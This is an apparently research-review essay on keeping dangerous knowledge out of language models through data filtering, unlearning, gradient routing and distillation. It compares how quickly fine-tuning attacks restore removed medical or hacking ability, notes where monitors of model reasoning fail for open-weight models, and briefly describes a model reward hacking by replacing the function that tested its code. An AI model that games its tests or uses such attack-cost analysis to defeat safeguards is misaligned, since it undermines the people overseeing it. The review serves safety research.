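Filtering's advantage over RMU depends partly on how thorough the filter is. Rathi and Radford found that, to return to the unfiltered model's loss, models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as models unlearned with RMU. Models trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Document filtering lets many short medical passages through, so the model has less left to relearn. The 1.5 and 13 figures come from the same models, attack and version of RMU, so only the filter can account for the difference.

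The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, but its loss dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Ranking the methods by their loss before fine-tuning would therefore have been misleading.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover under every method. The share fell fastest for RMU, so the advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size. Experiments on models of 254 million and 1.8 billion parameters would probably give different ratios even if everything else were the same.

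The choice of attack also affects the results. Rathi and Radford picked the learning rate at which each model recovered in the fewest steps, and Glarou and Jaggi picked the learning rate and schedule that needed the fewest tokens, as a competent attacker would. A poorly tuned attack makes every safeguard look stronger, and may overstate the strength of some more than others.

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models of every size on the same 0.5 million tokens, although the larger models had originally trained on far more text. This was about 20% of the text their smallest model would have seen in one restricted domain during ordinary training, but only about 0.2% for the largest. Larger models appeared more resistant to fine-tuning, but having less fine-tuning data relative to their original training would produce some of that difference by itself. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this and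 describe the test as a model of a limited adversary.

### A filtered model that recovered after 0.10 million tokens

Glarou and Jaggi report a result that seems to contradict the others. They counted how many tokens from PubMed each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text, in millions:

| Parameters | Document filtering | RMU after document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
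|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The largest model trained with document filtering needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to recover. That is less than a third of the text in a single step of its pretraining. It amounts to about 75,000 words, or roughly a dozen research papers, which is too little to learn medicine from.

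The filtered model probably learned something else, and may have matched the target largely by getting used to the format of scientific papers. The target was the loss of the unfiltered model, which had trained on educational web pages, while PubMed consists of scientific papers. A few papers are enough to teach a model their headings, citations and statistical phrases, and learning these lowers its loss on other papers on any topic. A control would be to fine-tune the unfiltered model on the same papers and use its new, lower loss as the target.

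This would also explain much of the gap between 0.10 million tokens and the 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. They trained and tested their models on Wikipedia, so the models had no new format to learn. Their steps were also much larger, and one step contained more text from the forget domain than Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed in total. Even RMU, the weakest method in Shilov and colleagues' comparison, took over 100 times as many tokens as this filtered model. The absolute numbers are therefore a poor basis for judging which filter worked better.

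O'Brien and colleagues avoided the format problem by testing factual questions, which may be why their filtered models resisted fine-tuning for so much longer. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs facts and procedures, so this test is closer to the real concern. A low loss on medical papers is easier to achieve and less useful to an attacker.

The quick recovery could also fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, if the model mainly recovered the broad concepts of medicine. But the PubMed loss curve would look the same if the model had instead learned the format or used medical knowledge that document filtering left behind.

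The figure still weakens one common argument for filtering. The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as the models grew, even though the largest had trained on nine times as much text as the smallest. If the trend continued, a large model would need a negligible amount of training for this kind of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi say that all the budgets in their study are small in absolute terms.

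RMU looks slightly better than document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's table, but it did worse in Rathi and Radford's experiment. The results are compatible because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so they measured the effect of adding RMU to filtering. It increased the number of tokens needed by 34% to 47%.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, adds gradient ascent to pretraining. The model trains on a filtered corpus as usual, but every 50 steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter removed:

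θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical(θ)

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting these documents. The constant c, which sets the strength of the step, was 5 in most of the main runs and 3 in the largest. The method adds about 2% to the computation and makes the model somewhat worse at biology.

Suppression had a larger effect in larger models, tripling the number of tokens needed for recovery in the smallest and multiplying it by 20 in the largest. These figures are averages over three fine-tuning runs, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. Even 2.09 million tokens is just 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data, so the method makes the attack require more fine-tuning data but doesn't prevent it.

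It is surprising that gradient ascent works better here, because it is one of the easiest kinds of unlearning to reverse when applied to a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the gradient ascent steps suppress medical predictions while the ordinary training steps in between keep rebuilding useful predictions about everything else. In small models, they also tried six objectives more elaborate than gradient ascent, such as training the model to imitate an earlier version of itself on medical text, but gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to their training data, which seemed to make models only slightly slower to learn the real material.

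DETER may do more than keep medical knowledge out of a model. Document filtering leaves some medicine in the corpus, and suppression may prevent the model from learning it. If that were the only effect, token filtering should give similar protection, since it removes much more of the medical text. But at the largest model size, recovery by fine-tuning took nine times as many tokens after suppression as after token filtering. This suggests that a suppressed model can be harder to teach than one that merely lacks the knowledge. Token filtering only approximates a model that has seen no medical text, and a comparison with such a model would settle the question.

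The extra resistance also seems to fade as fine-tuning continues. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models up to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, or about 16 million tokens for the largest. By then, the models with suppression or token filtering did about equally badly on the answers to medical exam questions, and both did worse than the models with document filtering. Suppression seems to have slowed early relearning more than it limited what the model could eventually learn from those papers.

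A comparison of two versions of DETER shows again that the starting loss can be a misleading measure of resistance to recovery. Training programs use running averages of past gradients to adjust each step, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used shared averages in a model with 113 million parameters, the loss on PubMed ended up 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for separate averages. Yet the two versions took almost the same number of tokens to recover, because nearly all the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

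Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether DETER reduces the remaining medical knowledge or changes how the network organises it. Examining the models' internals could help answer this, but so far the evidence comes only from how the models behave during fine-tuning.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on absent and suppressed knowledge in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. The second model represented the ideal result of unlearning Korean, because it had never been trained on Korean documents.

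Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy the English model's predictions on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost exactly the same predictions as the English model. But when all three models were fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned much faster than the other student, which learned about as slowly as the English model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forget domain and addition and subtraction as the retain domain.

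The students behaved alike before fine-tuning, so their different starting weights probably explain the difference in speed. Training a model to behave like an ignorant one is therefore not enough to make it ignorant. This is a problem for any unlearning method evaluated only on the model's outputs.

It also suggests a way to make unlearning last. Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning methods, including RMU and MaxEnt, to the model with both abilities, then trained a new student network to copy the resulting teacher. The student learned from the teacher's predictions instead of the actual next words, so it acquired the teacher's English but only its poor predictions about Korean. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, because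 the teacher effectively does the filtering, but it depends on a good teacher. RMU gave weaker results in arithmetic, where it had damaged addition and subtraction and removed less of the multiplication and division.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

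where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. If both α and β are 1, nothing of the old network remains. Larger values of α made the student more resistant but meant more training to restore its other abilities. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the compute. There was no setting that gave full robustness for almost nothing, as one might have hoped if the knowledge sat in a small, separate part of the network.

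UNDO did less well in a more realistic test, when Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a finished model from Google, with α at 0.25 and no noise. It made unlearning more robust on the biology and computer security parts of WMDP, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between robustness and MMLU score. They attribute the weaker results to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that a longer phase would restore the performance of a model this size.

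### Whether slow recovery depends on the category

Knowledge that a model never stored should be slow to return, whatever the reason for withholding it, and even if it doesn't form a natural or named category. For example, if developers removed a million random documents from a corpus, the model would lack any fact that appeared only in those documents, and an attacker would have to supply it.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, come close to testing this. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons, which were active for all articles, and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random number generator seeded with the article's identity chose 100 neurons from the pool to be active. Articles on related subjects therefore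 had no more neurons in common than unrelated articles did.

Switching off the neurons assigned to an article removed the facts that a model retrained without the article also lacked. Facts that other articles repeated remained, as one would expect, and so did facts that the retrained model could infer. Developers can therefore make even a single encyclopedia article removable by assigning neurons to it at random, regardless of its subject.

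Ghosal and colleagues tested recovery on the Harry Potter books. They trained a second model on the books and ordinary web text, switched off the neurons assigned to the books, and fine-tuned it on part of the series. It relearned at nearly the same rate as a model that had never trained on the books. When they applied NPO to an ordinary model, the unlearning failed within 10 steps of fine-tuning. The books form a coherent subject, so the study did not test recovery for a truly arbitrary set of documents, though the method does not depend on coherence.

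A natural category might even be easier to relearn than an arbitrary one. If medical documents have a lot in common, training on some of them should help a model predict the rest. Randomly chosen documents share little beyond what the model already learned from the rest of the corpus, so training on half of them would teach it few of the facts found only in the other half. Slow recovery is therefore good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but it is no evidence that the boundary follows a natural division.

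## How models sort unlabelled examples

Absorption occurs when a network learns unlabelled examples of the forget domain in the parameters designated for that domain. It is a better test than slow relearning of whether networks follow human categories.

Leakage measures how far absorption fails. It is the share of unlabelled forget-domain text that in effect trains the part of the network developers will keep.

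### Why labelled examples attract unlabelled ones

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why gradient routing worked even when they routed only a small part of the relevant text. Training on labelled examples teaches some neurons in the designated part of the network to respond to patterns in those examples. These neurons also respond to similar unlabelled examples and improve the predictions for them. Since prediction errors drive learning, the rest of the network then learns little from the unlabelled examples.

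A model with only two weights is enough to see how this works. Let w_r be a weight that developers will keep and w_f one that they will delete, and suppose the model should output 1 for every Spanish example:

prediction = w_r + w_f

loss = ½(1 − w_r − w_f)²

The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −(1 − w_r − w_f), so with a learning rate of 0.5, an unlabelled example raises each weight by half the remaining error. A labelled example raises only w_f. Starting from 0, four of them would bring w_f to about 0.94.

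Suppose labelled examples have brought w_f to 0.9 while w_r is still 0. The error on the next unlabelled example is 0.1, so w_r moves by only 0.05. If w_f were also 0, the error would be 1 and w_r would move by 0.5. Once developers delete w_f, the model outputs 0.05 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Filtering does worse than either, because a filtered model has no w_f to reduce the error, and repeated unlabelled examples would bring w_r to 1.

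The order of the examples also matters. If an unlabelled example comes first, both weights rise to 0.5. The prediction is then correct, so the labelled examples that follow have no error to correct. This makes some leakage early in training hard to avoid.

Absorption also requires labelled and unlabelled examples to share a feature. Suppose an unlabelled Spanish example looks nothing like the labelled ones, so it activates a different pair of weights, both still at 0. The error is then 1, and the kept weight in that pair moves by 0.5, just as it would without any labels. The shared feature doesn't have to be one that people have a name for. A network might absorb the unlabelled documents in a cluster that people wouldn't group together, but fail to absorb those in a familiar category whose members have little in common as text.

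The two-weight model leaves out one effect that could strengthen absorption. In a network with several layers, a signal passes through a chain of weights, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the others in the chain. A path that is already strong therefore learns faster than a weak one. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may amplify the features that cause it.

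Cloud and colleagues also compared against DEMix, an older design in which only one domain's block runs at a time. When a story in the forget domain has no label, DEMix runs the block for ordinary text, and the forget block takes no part in the prediction. In the example, w_f drops out of the sum and the error stays at 1. DEMix's forget block should therefore absorb nothing from unlabelled stories. In the experiments, deleting that block removed the knowledge only when every forget story had a label.

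### Extending a label from one word

In an early experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Wherever the next word was "California", they let the gradient through only one dimension of the activations that each middle layer passes to the next. After training, they looked for the tokens whose output vectors (the parameters that turn the model's activations into a probability for each token) aligned most closely with that dimension. "California" came first, followed by fragments and variants of the word, then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. Adding a constant to that dimension made the model write about California.

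Nobody had routed the other names. What they share seems to be something like "American places that turn up in similar sentences". The group includes both Sacramento, which is in California, and Texas, which isn't, so it doesn't quite match a human category. Similar words also tend to have similar output vectors in ordinary models, so Oregon might have ended up close to California's dimension just because it resembles California, without the model having stored anything it learned about Oregon there.

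Cloud and colleagues tested absorption more directly in the experiment with children's stories about trees, by hiding the labels of some of these stories and treating them as ordinary text. Filtering worked better with complete labels, but when any were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, both immediately and after retraining on 64 such stories. Gradient routing still harmed performance on other stories more. The category was easy to extend to unlabelled tree stories because they contain the same keywords as labelled ones.

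### Removing Spanish when some of the labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. They used a language model to translate all the English stories into Spanish. The English text came to 466 million tokens and the Spanish to 718 million, because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and breaks Spanish into more pieces. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in each block for Spanish. They then moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data, which SGTM uses to update every parameter.

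To measure leakage, they first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss for each amount. For any SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from the Spanish that the filter misses in the ordinary way.

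The SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, 20% of the Spanish in its training data. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two token counts, called leakage, was 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for all tested unlabelled shares up to 40%.

Two details of the method bias this estimate in opposite directions. Shilov and colleagues left out their usual correction for tokens that ablation makes almost impossible, so the true figure may be higher. But the embeddings, which ablation doesn't remove, were also trained on labelled Spanish. Any Spanish knowledge they gained from labelled stories is counted as leakage from unlabelled ones, which makes the estimate too high.

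The corrected losses are consistent with the leakage figures. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model ended up with almost the same Spanish loss as a model trained on no Spanish. A model trained on filtered data that still contained the same 1% learned noticeably more Spanish. However, SGTM made the model worse at English than filtering did, with a final English loss about equal to the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

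Shilov and colleagues also simulated classifiers that wrongly label some English stories as Spanish as well as missing some Spanish ones. Across most combinations of the two kinds of error, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, and its advantage was largest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. SGTM usually had a higher loss on English, but the gap shrank as the classifier got worse. The method is therefore easiest to justify when labels are imperfect.

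### Leakage in larger models

Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The number of units reserved for Spanish stayed the same, so their share of each MLP layer fell from an eighth to a thirty-second. This makes the trend more impressive, because a smaller share might be expected to absorb less.

If the trend continued, large models would need less careful labels under gradient routing. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on deliberately poisoned training data, in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. For a filter, that would mean that larger models need more accurate classifiers. But an eightfold range of very small models is a weak basis for predictions about large ones. The larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so the trend could be due to size, longer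 training or both.

### Where the gradients go

Low leakage could have causes other than absorption, so Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients directly. They ran a trained SGTM model on new stories without masking and computed the relative gradient norm |∇L|/|θ| for each part of the network. This is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the parameters it would change.

Spanish stories mainly updated the parameters designated for Spanish, and English stories mainly updated the rest, which developers keep. The designated parameters received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, while the kept parameters received only slightly stronger updates from English than from Spanish.

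This fits the first half of the absorption account better than the second. Spanish text clearly activates the features built for it, but it still produces sizeable gradients in parameters that should learn nothing from it. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't match their low leakage figures and suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For instance, updates in many different directions could largely cancel out.

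The model they examined had also trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows where an unlabelled Spanish story would go once the separation is complete. It doesn't show how the separation develops when labels are missing from the start, which is when the two-weight example predicts the most leakage.

### Is Spanish too easy?

Spanish is among the easiest categories to separate, because a network can sort the stories with only a crude detector of Spanish words. The Spanish stories are translations of the English ones, so differences in topic could not help the network, but it also had to recognise only the language. A network would have much weaker clues for separating two kinds of biology.

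The Wikipedia experiment is a harder test because biology shares most of its vocabulary with neighbouring fields and the classifier's mistakes arose naturally. SGTM seemed to absorb some biology there too, but Shilov and colleagues couldn't calculate leakage because they had no perfect labels for Wikipedia.

How the labels went missing matters at least as much. In the Spanish experiment, the unlabelled stories were a random sample, so they resembled the labelled ones. With 20% unlabelled, the network still had 574 million tokens of labelled Spanish to learn from. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. A classifier trained on scientific papers might miss the same information in a forum post, and the post might also lack the features that would lead the network to absorb it. The experiments with "California" and with the 20 virology words are closer to this situation, because the labels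 covered only a narrow part of the subject. Their results are also much weaker than the Spanish ones.

An informative control would repeat the Spanish experiment with two other forget domains. One would be a random set of stories, which should leak heavily because its labelled and unlabelled stories have no distinctive feature in common. The other would be a cluster that a network finds in the data but that has no ordinary name. If the network absorbed this cluster as well as it absorbs Spanish, absorption would be evidence that networks form their own categories, but only weak evidence that they prefer human ones.

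### GRAM with half the labels removed

Roland and colleagues tested absorption with more realistic subjects, in models with 400 million parameters. They used the same four restricted domains as in their main test but removed half the labels. On unlabelled batches, GRAM used the core and all four modules to make predictions, and updated all of them. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general text.

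With every module deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, where 1 would match an ordinary model. The ratio was 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. This gap of 0.03 in general performance is too small to explain the gap of 0.25 on the restricted subjects.

This reverses the usual ranking, in which filtering is the standard that other methods try to match. Filtering can't remove restricted text that it doesn't recognise, but GRAM gives the network a separate place to store what it learns from that text.

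The result is limited evidence that networks sort text by human subjects. Roland and colleagues tested only the version with all four modules deleted, so an unlabelled virology paper could have ended up in the cybersecurity module without changing the score. The experiment therefore shows that the network separated restricted text from general text, but not whether it separated the restricted subjects from one another. The half of the labels that were missing had again been chosen at random. The virology papers also came from a different archive than the general papers, so differences in house style may have helped the network tell them apart.

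They also shrank each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP layer to 1.25%, which they found necessary for good performance, though they don't say why. Large modules may have learned so much from the unlabelled general text, since there was far more of it than restricted text, that deleting the modules would have damaged the core's general abilities.

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but say they haven't investigated this directly. A natural next step would be to measure gradients on the unlabelled batches, as Shilov and colleagues did for Spanish.

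### What filtered models can still tell apart

Filtering removes the forget domain from a model's training data, so researchers can test whether the model still recognises that domain. Rathi and Radford did this by training linear probes on about 2 million tokens to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, so it can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in an accessible form.

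Models trained on filtered text did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. On its face, this is strong evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the models seem to have a concept of medicine despite having read almost nothing about it.

Rathi and Radford give a simpler explanation. Medical tokens are unfamiliar to a model trained without them, so a probe can succeed by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, even if the model doesn't represent what the unfamiliar ones are about.

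To test this, they trained probes to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Both are unfamiliar to a filtered model, so a probe can't use unfamiliarity to tell them apart. Token-filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model, although they could still distinguish either specialty from non-medical text. Document-filtered models did better than token-filtered ones, presumably because they had seen more medical text.

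Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions. The model pretrained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model pretrained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Models seem to learn this kind of rule easily when there is a sharp difference between the tokens they saw in pretraining and those they didn't, and document filtering makes that difference less sharp.

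If this explanation is right, the filter created much of the boundary that the probes detected. One could check this by filtering out an arbitrary set of tokens and training a probe to find them. If the probe did as well as it does for medicine, its success with medicine would be no evidence that medicine is a natural category. Rathi and Radford ran the two-specialty test only on models with 61 million parameters. Larger filtered models might infer more from the medical traces that remain, and the gap between specialties might close as the broader gap did.

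The unfiltered model gives better evidence about natural categories. It was trained on all the tokens, so unfamiliarity can't explain why a probe could tell medicine from other subjects and one specialty from another. Ordinary training evidently makes both distinctions easy to read from the activations. But researchers supplied the categories when they trained the probes, and a probe might do equally well on many distinctions that nobody tried.

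### Learning a category from poor labels

Rathi and Radford's classifiers also test whether networks can extend a category to unlabelled examples, in this case from poor labels. Each classifier is a linear probe on a pretrained model, so it relies on features the model learned before anyone labelled the examples.

In the first experiment, researchers labelled whole documents or sentences as medical or not and gave every token the label of the text around it, so "the" in an article about heart surgery counted as medical. Classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly worse than classifiers trained on token-by-token labels, both at finding individual medical tokens and as filters in models of up to 521 million parameters, although as filters they fell further behind as the models grew. The crude labels probably worked because "the" appears under both labels and "catheter" almost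 always under one, so the errors largely cancel out.

In the second experiment, Rathi and Radford trained probes on a model with 13 million parameters, used them to label new text, and trained a probe on their 224-million-parameter classifier model using only those labels. The larger model's probe classified tokens more accurately than the smaller model's. It had apparently learned the pattern behind the labels without copying all of the mistakes, as one would expect if the larger model already had a feature close to "medical".

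For documents, the stronger classifier was consistently worse than its teacher. This may be because it had less data. The full training set had 128,000 documents but 8.2 million labelled tokens, so a document classifier had far fewer labels from which to average out the errors. This explanation is at least as plausible as the idea that "medical" is a natural category for words but an unnatural one for documents, many of which mix subjects.

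Part of the classifiers' skill also came from the choice of pretraining text. Rathi and Radford took half of the 224-million-parameter model's pretraining text from medical papers because they had found that this improved classification. The model's feature for medicine is therefore partly a result of that choice.

Behaviour may be harder to label this way than subject matter. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to use a direction in a model's activations to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded. The model was solving programming problems and could cheat by replacing the function that tested its answers. Routing based on these labels worked in this toy environment but not in realistic ones. The post describes the toy environment as confounded.

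## Knowledge that crosses the boundary

A filter can find every document in the forget domain and still leave a model able to do what the developers wanted to prevent. Better labels do little to stop this, because the model may learn the same ability from permitted text, get the missing facts from a prompt, or infer them.

### Entanglement

Researchers who work on gradient routing call two capabilities entangled when a network that learns one also learns the other. For example, when a network learns to compress images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its code also keeps enough detail to redraw the digits 5 to 9, presumably because all ten consist of similar strokes. Removing every 9 from the training images therefore doesn't stop the network from learning to encode a 9.

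Entanglement depends on the learning method as well as the capabilities. Wybitul and colleagues made biology easier to separate from other knowledge by changing how their models learned from Wikipedia, without changing the articles. Entanglement can also run mostly in one direction. For example, a medical student has to learn a good deal of biology, but a botanist doesn't need to learn medicine.

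Information about human society is an extreme case of overlap. It appears in recipes, software manuals and physics lectures, so a filter that removed all of it would leave very little text. Some researchers hope that routing a few central concepts about people into removable parameters would be enough to limit what a model can work out about them. Medicine and biology overlap much less, and researchers have measured the extent.

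### How far the damage spreads

Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, on a corpus without medical documents and used gradient ascent at regular intervals to suppress its medical knowledge. Its loss on the correct answers to exam questions was higher than an ordinary model's by 4.09 in medicine, 0.59 in biology and 0.16 in general academic subjects.

Removing medical knowledge damaged the model's knowledge of biology nearly four times as much as its knowledge of general subjects, though only a seventh as much as its knowledge of medicine. If medicine had a sharp boundary, biology would have been damaged no more than history or physics.

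Most of the damage to biology came from filtering, which by itself raised the biology loss by 0.44. Subtracting the effect of the filter at each model size leaves what suppression added:

| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Biology as a share of medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +2.55 | +0.52 | +0.07 | 20% |
| 224 million | +2.95 | +0.43 | +0.05 | 15% |
| 521 million | +3.42 | +0.30 | +0.16 | 9% |
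| 1.03 billion | +2.82 | +0.15 | +0.13 | 5% |

In the largest model, suppression hurt biology hardly more than it hurt general subjects. One likely reason is that suppression used only documents from the most medical 5%, while the filter removed the most medical 20% of the corpus, which probably included a lot of ordinary biology. So a model can lose knowledge of a neighbouring field simply because the filter removed text about it, even if the network stores the two fields largely separately.

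The trend in the last column suggests that larger networks separate medicine from biology more cleanly. This is weak evidence, because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used gentler suppression for the largest one. The subtraction also assumes that the effects of filtering and suppression add up.

Exams also separate the subjects only loosely. School and college biology includes human physiology and genetics, which doctors also need, so part of the biology loss is a loss of medical knowledge. Scoring questions about the human body separately from questions about plants would show how much. If the loss were concentrated in the questions about the body, the boundary enforced by training would fall within biology, and the model would have kept the rest of the subject largely intact.

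There are also hints that networks separate medicine from biology gradually. Glarou and Jaggi varied when suppression began. In their model with 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through pretraining made medicine somewhat harder to relearn than starting at the beginning, but did more harm to biology and general subjects. Starting early did relatively worse in smaller models. They suggest that early in training a network still uses the same features for medicine and other subjects, so gradient ascent damages both, and that larger networks may get past this stage sooner. Rathi and Radford similarly found that, in a finished model, features from later layers were better for labelling medical tokens. They suspect that the distinction between medicine and biology becomes clearer toward the end of the network.

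### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still read about the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they gave their filtered models the abstracts of relevant papers. They had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that experts could answer without the abstract, and that other people would find hard without it but trivial with it. The test therefore measures only basic reading comprehension. A filtered model that passes it might still miss a mistake in a long laboratory protocol, because noticing the mistake takes background knowledge that the protocol doesn't supply.

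It is hard to see how a filter could stop a model from finding answers in a virology abstract it is given, because the model learns that skill from every kind of text.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this weakness mattered much in practice. They expected the model to add little, because anyone who can connect it to a search engine can also search for themselves. They also suggested that a company with a closed model could make use of the weakness by training one filtered model and giving trusted customers access to a database of restricted material for the model to consult. Like GRAM's removable modules, this would give different users access to different knowledge, but the company could update the database without any training.

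### Working out what is missing

Filters usually judge one document at a time, but a fact can be spread over several. Suppose a filter removes every text that gives the date of a battle. A surviving letter mentions that the battle took place three days after a fair, and a surviving town record gives the date of the fair. Neither text contains the date of the battle, so the filter keeps both, and a reader who has seen both can add three days. In the extreme case, if F is the removed fact and X₁ and X₂ are the two documents,

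I(F ; X₁) = 0, I(F ; X₂) = 0, but I(F ; X₁, X₂) = H(F)

Each document alone gives no information about the fact, but together they determine it. This is the reverse of the redundancy in natural latents, where any one part of a system can be removed because the others carry the same information. Developers could guard against redundancy by finding every copy, but to catch combinations they would have to check sets of documents, and a corpus of 400 million documents has about 8 × 10^16 pairs.

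Language models make some inferences of this kind. When Ghosal and colleagues removed individual Wikipedia articles from a model's knowledge, some facts stayed because a model retrained without the article could infer them from the rest. Inference may also help explain why Rathi and Radford's models recovered medical knowledge more easily after loss masking than after token removal, since masking leaves the medical words visible in context.

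A sufficiently capable model might not need hints. Someone could describe the effect they want without naming a weapon, and a model that knows chemistry and can plan might work out a design from general principles. To prevent this by removing knowledge, developers would have to remove the chemistry or the ability to reason, which would make the model much less useful. On this view, filtering works only on models that aren't capable enough to be very dangerous.

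I find it helpful to separate facts that follow from theory from facts that someone had to measure.

Theory can rule out some reactions, but nobody can deduce from general principles exactly which mutations make a particular virus spread more easily. A model without the experimental results would have to guess or run the experiments.

Long derivations are also prone to error. If a plan takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, the chance that the whole plan is right is only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. But if the model can check each step and has three independent tries, the chance per step rises to 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and the chance for the whole plan rises to 98%. Checking a step takes seconds in software, but in biology it can take days and requires laboratory equipment. Filtering should therefore work better for biology than for hacking, even against equally capable models.

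Rathi and Radford accept that very capable models might recover what a filter removed, but argue that filtering would still be useful. Such a model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject before answering, which would give a monitoring system much more to examine than a short answer from memory. This argument holds only if the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning, and if the model has to write that reasoning down. Neither condition is safe to assume. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a monitor, so the argument is weakest for the models that most need built-in safeguards.

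For open-weight models, the better reply is that filtering makes misuse more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more for little extra money, so computing power is a poor barrier. Good training material is harder to get. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. This barrier would weaken if another model could write the material.

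### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The filtering experiments mostly concern factual knowledge in fairly small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, provides evidence about a practical skill in a very large model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent.

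Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning (where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

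It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

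The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. In percentage points, it kept 83% of the unfiltered model's improvement over K3. Scores close to 100% have little room to rise, so a fairer measure may be the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. By that measure, the released model kept 73% of the improvement.

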